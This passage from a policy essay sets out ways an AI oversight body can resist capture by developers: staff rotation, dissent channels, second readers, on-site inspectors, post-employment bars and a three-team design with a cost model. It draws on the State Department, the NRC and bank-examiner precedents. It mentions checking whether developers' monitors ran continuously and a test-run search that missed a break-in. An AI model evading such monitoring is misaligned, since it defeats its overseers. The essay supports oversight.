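A small oversight body cannot follow up every report, and the most prominent complaints may come from an organized campaign. It could give priority to reports that include a full conversation or steps for reproducing the problem, and to similar accounts from people who appear unconnected. Outside researchers could check some of these reports on the public product before the body uses its limited time with the developer. Researchers also make mistakes, but if theirs differ from the developer's, the body can use each source to help catch the other's errors.

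Public reports can also protect employees. If users have already complained that a safeguard fails, the oversight body can cite their complaints when it asks the developer for records, and the developer has less reason to suspect that an employee was the source. But the body should not wait for complaints before it asks about internal models, because the public never uses them.

When the developer searches its records and finds nothing, the body should ask what the search covered and have someone else check a sample before it dismisses the outside report. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and still missed a break-in.

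## Rotation, dissent channels and second opinions inside the overseeing body

Reports from employees, researchers and users are of little use to an oversight body whose staff see events as the developer does, because the staff may explain the reports away. Foreign ministries, nuclear regulators and bank supervisors have all tried to keep their staff from adopting the views of the governments or companies they deal with, but they have seldom measured the results.

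### Kissinger's Global Outlook Program

American diplomats usually spend two or three years in a post before the State Department moves them. Michael Rubin's *Kissinger’s legacy in the Foreign Service* (Washington Examiner, 2023) attributes this pattern to Henry Kissinger, who became secretary of state in 1973 and thought too many regional experts made excuses for their host countries.

Short tours alone could not solve this, because an officer could move from Cairo to Amman to Damascus and keep the same outlook. Diplomats often trace Kissinger's next step, the Global Outlook Program (GLOP), to a 1974 conference in Mexico City, where he met American ambassadors to Latin America and decided that they knew too little about the rest of the world. GLOP moved officers to regions where they had not worked. One officer interviewed by ADST went from NATO affairs to the embassy in Beirut after a six-month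 economics course to prepare him.

*Improvement of the Foreign Service*, a memorandum by Davis, who ran the department's personnel system, reached Kissinger's office in late 1974. It reported that the transfers were broadening officers' outlook, though some still resisted leaving familiar regions. Davis also wanted about a tenth of officers to be working elsewhere at any time, including in state and local government, so that they stayed in touch with American society. In May 1975, *The Professional Service of the Department of State*, by his successor, Laise, described a larger obstacle to transfers. Ambassadors and regional bureaus could veto even junior assignments, and officers could turn down postings they disliked, so the people most attached to a region had considerable power to keep its specialists there.

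Critics thought the programme went too far. An opinion piece in The Foreign Service Journal (2006) claimed that it had deprived the department of much of its knowledge of the Middle East, because many Arabic specialists took better-paid jobs elsewhere rather than serve in other regions. Nobody seems to have published a count of those who left, or a comparison of embassy reports before and after. But the complaint persisted, and Goshko (1987), in *Clout and Morale Decline*, reported a widespread belief that the promotion system now penalised the officers with the most language and regional expertise.

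Rotation can also make selection worse. Rubin points out that diplomats who lack the time to understand a country come to rely on local contacts that one officer passes to the next. These diplomats may be less attached to the host country than a long-serving expert, but they are also less able to tell when someone is misleading them. Experience of other countries can also mislead diplomats, as it misled Anthony Parsons in Iran.

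### Were the Arabists captured?

Robert Kaplan's *The Arabists* (1993) is the best-known account of the problem that GLOP was meant to solve. *Endangered Species*, a favourable review by Kramer (1994), summarises its argument. Some of the first Arabic-speaking American diplomats were the sons of missionaries, born in Lebanon and sympathetic to Arab nationalism. They and their successors had to spend long periods away from a changing America to acquire their skills. After 1973, when the United States began to broker peace between Israel and its neighbours, the State Department replaced many of them with diplomats who knew both sides.

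Kaplan's harshest chapter is about April Glaspie, the ambassador to Iraq. In July 1990 she told Saddam Hussein that the United States had no opinion on his border dispute with Kuwait, and he invaded a week later. Kaplan thought she believed in the policy of conciliating Saddam to the end. Richard Parker, a retired ambassador, replied in a review that President Bush and Secretary of State James Baker had made that policy and specialists had only carried it out. In Kaplan and Pipes (1995), *Letters to the Editor*, Kaplan called the review "an impressive rebuttal", though he still contrasted the Arabists with the Balkan specialists who had protested against American policy in Yugoslavia.

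Glaspie's case is therefore weak evidence of clientitis, since an ambassador with no sympathy for Iraq would have received much the same instructions. Kaplan's hero, Hume Horan, was also an Arabist, and his Arabic was reportedly the best of his generation. As ambassador to Sudan in 1984, he helped arrange the airlift of Ethiopian Jews to Israel. Kolodner (2000), in *The Arabists*, expected the next generation of less specialised diplomats to avoid some of their predecessors' mistakes but also miss some of their successes.

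### Rotating AI inspectors

Factory audits provide better evidence on rotation. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers to global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before. They may have become more lenient, or some factories may have improved between visits. Teams with more training and experience reported more violations. An overseer should therefore move inspectors between sites but keep them in the same line of work, whereas GLOP took people away from the subjects they knew best.

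AI oversight suits this kind of rotation, because someone who can test OpenAI's monitoring already knows most of what they need to test Anthropic's. The inspector would still have to learn the new developer's systems. If that takes three months, it uses an eighth of a two-year posting or a quarter of a one-year posting. Two years seems a reasonable compromise, with half of each team changing at a time so that someone always remembers what the developer said last year.

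Developers will object if an inspector moves directly from their offices to a competitor's. Charnock and colleagues list contractual cooling-off periods among the ways to protect developers' trade secrets. An oversight body could address this concern by bringing inspectors back to its own offices for six months between postings.

Rotating staff between developers would not help those who share the outlook of the whole AI industry. Davis's idea of sending people to other parts of government is more promising for them. An evaluator who spent six months with a consumer protection agency would meet people harmed by AI products and work with colleagues who do not know anyone at Anthropic.

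### The Dissent Channel

Rotation takes years to change an organisation, but a diplomat may need to object right away. Since 1971, American diplomats have been able to write to the secretary of state through the Dissent Channel. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State’s “Dissent Channel”* (2017) explains that Secretary William Rogers created it on the advice of an internal task force on creativity, to hear well-argued ideas that would not otherwise reach senior officials.

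A dissent message goes to the Policy Planning Staff, the secretary of state's in-house think tank, which passes it to the secretary and a few other senior officials. The staff are supposed to acknowledge it within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60. The State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* (1998) provides for disciplinary action against anyone who retaliates against the authors or reveals their names to unauthorised people. It also limits the channel to questions of foreign policy, so an officer cannot use it to complain about management.

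Diplomats have sent an average of almost nine dissent messages a year, with a record 33 in 1977, according to a history in The Foreign Service Journal. By 2005, during the Iraq war, the number had fallen to a handful, which The Foreign Service Journal (2005) took as a sign that people were afraid to contradict the administration.

No one has measured how the State Department's dissent channel affects policy. The first message, from Dacca, did not change policy at the time, though it won support inside the department for the signers' view of the killings. In July 2021, 23 officials at the embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government might collapse soon after American troops left. The Taliban took the city a month later, before the withdrawal was complete. Secretary of State Antony Blinken told Congress that he had read the message and that some of what it proposed was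 already under way.

Just Security's *Congress Can Investigate the Afghanistan Withdrawal Without Compromising a Vital Dissent Channel* defends the channel as a way to alert leaders to problems that others have overlooked or buried. But its author never used the channel in a 40-year diplomatic career, and sometimes changed policy by other means. The rules against reprisal also protect dissenters only if leaders enforce them. Archer Blood lost his post despite the new procedure, and in 2017, when about 1,000 officials signed a message against President Trump's travel ban, his press secretary said they should accept the policy or leave.

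The Dissenter's *US Government Employees View Dissent Channels As Risky* reports that, unlike the State Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear plants, publishes how often staff use its dissent channel and what they disagree about. Each formal objection goes to a panel that includes someone from a list the dissenter proposed. The article still warns that using such channels can have negative consequences.

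An AI oversight body could copy the NRC's panel and statistics, but it should not expect many dissent messages. The Foreign Service had about 14,000 members in 2023. If an oversight body's 100 technical staff dissented at the same rate, it would receive about one message every 16 years. It would do better to ask for disagreement routinely. Before each report went out, everyone who worked on it could state separately whether they agreed with its conclusions and what they would change. Employees would then not have to decide to become dissenters, and a manager could not easily single out one person for speaking up.

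Asking for dissent does little when evaluators share the developer's outlook. An evaluator who sincerely agrees with the developer has nothing to object to, and if the whole team agrees, its unanimous approval will look more reassuring than it should.

### Inspecting the embassy

Inspectors can look for problems that an embassy's own staff no longer notice. American law requires the State Department's inspector general to inspect every embassy at least every five years, although Congress has often waived the deadline. The inspectors interview staff and examine the embassy's leadership, management and the quality of its reporting.

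The inspectors may also be too close to the people they inspect. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the inspector general for letting inspections be led by career diplomats, who would later return to ordinary posts and might work for people they had inspected. No study appears to have tested whether inspections make embassies less sympathetic to their hosts. In Tehran, the 1976 review recommended that the embassy widen its contacts, but little changed before the revolution.

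Inspectors could check whether an AI oversight body hears from enough independent sources by taking a sample of its assessments and listing everyone each team spoke to. If the list for one developer showed 60 conversations with managers and approved staff and two with anyone else, the inspectors would have a specific problem to raise, even if every statement in the assessment was accurate. National auditors could do the inspections, since they don't expect the oversight body to hire them. They would need technical advisers and should choose them from outside the same circle of evaluators.

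### Analysts who never meet the host

A ministry can also have analysts at home, who don't live among the sources, read the same reports as its diplomats. In October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau did this for South Vietnam. American commanders in Saigon, who worked closely with the South Vietnamese army, were reporting progress against the communist insurgents. The bureau used the Pentagon's own statistics to argue that the war had been going worse since July, with more insurgent attacks and fewer insurgents defecting. After a coup in November, American officials learned that the South Vietnamese had been inflating their reports.

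The analysts were right, but they soon lost some of their independence. After Defence Secretary Robert McNamara complained, Secretary of State Dean Rusk promised to consult McNamara's department before circulating any more military appraisals. This gave the people whose judgement the bureau had questioned a say in its later reports.

The CIA's analysts read the reports from Tehran at a distance in 1978, but they still made much the same mistake as the embassy. A government can also choose its second readers to get a particular answer. In 1976 the CIA invited a group of outside experts, known as Team B, to reassess its evidence on Soviet military power. The organisers chose them for their darker view of Soviet intentions. Team B reached more alarming conclusions than the CIA had, and several of its claims about Soviet weapons later proved exaggerated.

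The strongest evidence for second checks comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) changed the rules for about half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Because the experiment changed several rules at once, it cannot show how much the repeat measurements contributed.

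AI evaluators could repeat some measurements with little extra work. For example, a second analyst who has never dealt with the developer could read a random 5% of the transcripts an inspection relied on, without seeing the inspectors' conclusions. This would catch errors of interpretation, but not gaps in what the developer handed over.

### Inspectors who work on site

Charnock and colleagues name nuclear power and banking as industries that already use on-site inspection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. By law, the operator must give them an office and immediate access equivalent to an employee's, and must not warn staff that an inspector is coming. Evaluators embedded at AI developers have such arrangements only if the developer agrees to them.

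To keep inspectors objective, the NRC limits them to seven years at one plant. It also sends managers to observe them and specialists from its regional offices to inspect the same plant. Seven years may be long enough for an inspector to adopt the operator's outlook, but plants differ and take a long time to learn. The NRC has not published a comparison showing whether inspectors become more lenient towards the end of their stay.

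These protections did not prevent a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had stationed inspectors there throughout. The previous autumn, its managers had suspected that plants of this type might have cracks and had wanted Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but they let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that they did so largely to spare the owner expense. Limiting how long inspectors stay at a plant does not address sympathy among the managers above them.

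US law also restricts where bank examiners can work after they leave government. In 2004 a Senate inquiry found that Riggs Bank in Washington had helped Augusto Pinochet hide his money, and that the federal official who had led its examinations later took a job there. Congress responded by barring senior examiners from joining a bank within a year of leaving government if they had been responsible for examining it for at least two months of their final year.

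The reason for such a bar is plausible, and research on patents supports it. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) found that more bank regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was stricter. Banks may have been hiring them for their knowledge of demanding rules, which would give regulators a reason to be strict. Neither study tested the one-year bar.

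AI oversight bodies hire from developers and lose people to them. A ban on later working for any developer would deter many of the few people who can do the job. A narrower rule, like the one in banking, would bar inspectors for a year from joining a developer they had examined, so an inspector who had examined Anthropic could still go to Google DeepMind. The rule should cover everyone who shaped the assessment, since a junior engineer may judge the crucial test. The body could pay people during that year if they had no other suitable offer.

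Under a matching rule, new recruits should sell any shares in developers and stay out of assessments of their former employer for at least a year, though they could explain its systems to colleagues. A former OpenAI engineer may know which records to ask for, and the body would waste that knowledge by excluding the engineer altogether.

### Separating access, sources and conclusions

An oversight body could combine these measures by dividing its work among three teams. An access team would test models, request records and work in developers' offices. A sources team would hear from employees, outside researchers and users, and test public products itself. A comparison team would write the published findings and have no contact with developers or their critics.

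An assessment of a developer's monitoring might go as follows:

1. The comparison team writes a list of questions, such as whether the monitors ran without interruption over the past year.
2. The access and sources teams answer separately. Each gives a probability for every answer, describes its evidence and says what it could not see. The sources team removes details that could identify anyone.
3. The comparison team reads both sets of answers before either team sees the other's. It looks for disagreements and for questions on which one team had no evidence.
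4. The comparison team drafts further requests for records. It words them broadly and sends similar requests to every developer, so the access team can deliver them without knowing whether a tip lies behind them.
5. The access team corrects factual mistakes in the draft report, in writing, but cannot change its conclusions. A lawyer from outside the three teams handles the developer's requests for redactions, and the comparison team decides whether to tell readers that a redaction affects the findings.

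Suppose the access team is 90% confident that the monitors ran continuously, because the logs it received have no gaps. The sources team is 50% confident, based on one employee's report and an outside researcher's finding. The comparison team should ask what would explain both sets of evidence, such as a second set of logs that the developer never handed over, and request records that could settle the question, rather than simply average the estimates to 70%. If the disagreement remains, the team should state it in the report.

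This arrangement mainly reduces self-censorship. At OpenAI, METR's investigators had to think about future invitations while they wrote their report. Under this arrangement, the people who need the developer's goodwill do not write the conclusions, and can truthfully tell the developer so. It also reduces selection, since the sources team may know about records that the developer left out. It does the least to counter a shared outlook, especially if all three teams come from the same few organisations.

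The comparison team could also defer to the access team, which will usually have far more documents. Recruiting some of its members from other fields, such as nuclear safety or accident investigation, would help prevent this, as would including people who sincerely disagree. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that people with sincere objections stimulated better thinking in a group than people assigned to play devil's advocate.

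### What three teams would cost

A hypothetical body has 100 technical staff and assesses five developers twice a year. Under both designs, 20 people build tools and do research. Under the three-team design, access staff change developers every two years and need three months to learn the new systems each time. The single team does not rotate, and for simplicity its learning time is zero.

| | One team | Three teams |
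|---|---|---|
| Access | 80 | 52 |
| Sources | 0 | 16 |
| Comparison | 0 | 12 |
| Tools and research | 20 | 20 |
| Access staff at work after learning time | 80 | 45.5 |
| Access staff per developer | 16 | About 9 |

The three-team body would do about 43% less inspection. To keep the original amount, it would need about 91 access staff and about 140 people in total. At $200,000 per person a year, including overheads, the extra 40 people would cost about $8 million a year, roughly a tenth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget but four-fifths of CAISI's.

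Without extra money, the design is worthwhile only if the new teams find enough of what the smaller access team misses. Suppose the single team would find 50 of every 100 serious problems, and the smaller access team 40. The sources team would then have to find more than 10 of the remaining 60, or one in six, for the body to find more problems than before. If it found 40% of them, the body would find 64 problems. The sources team could fall short if employees were afraid to talk to it or if it heard mostly from people who already knew the access team. Nobody has tried this design on AI developers, so a body should test it on one developer before reorganising all its staff.

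Most overseers are much smaller than this. A small body could save money by using the full procedure only for its most important conclusions, or by rotating people less often. At a minimum, it could appoint one person who never meets the developer, give that person both the outside evidence and the inspectors' draft, and let them publish any disagreement. Two oversight bodies could also read each other's drafts, if their agreements with developers allowed it, so that each had a reader who had not spent the previous month in the developer's offices. This would take perhaps a few weeks' work for each report.
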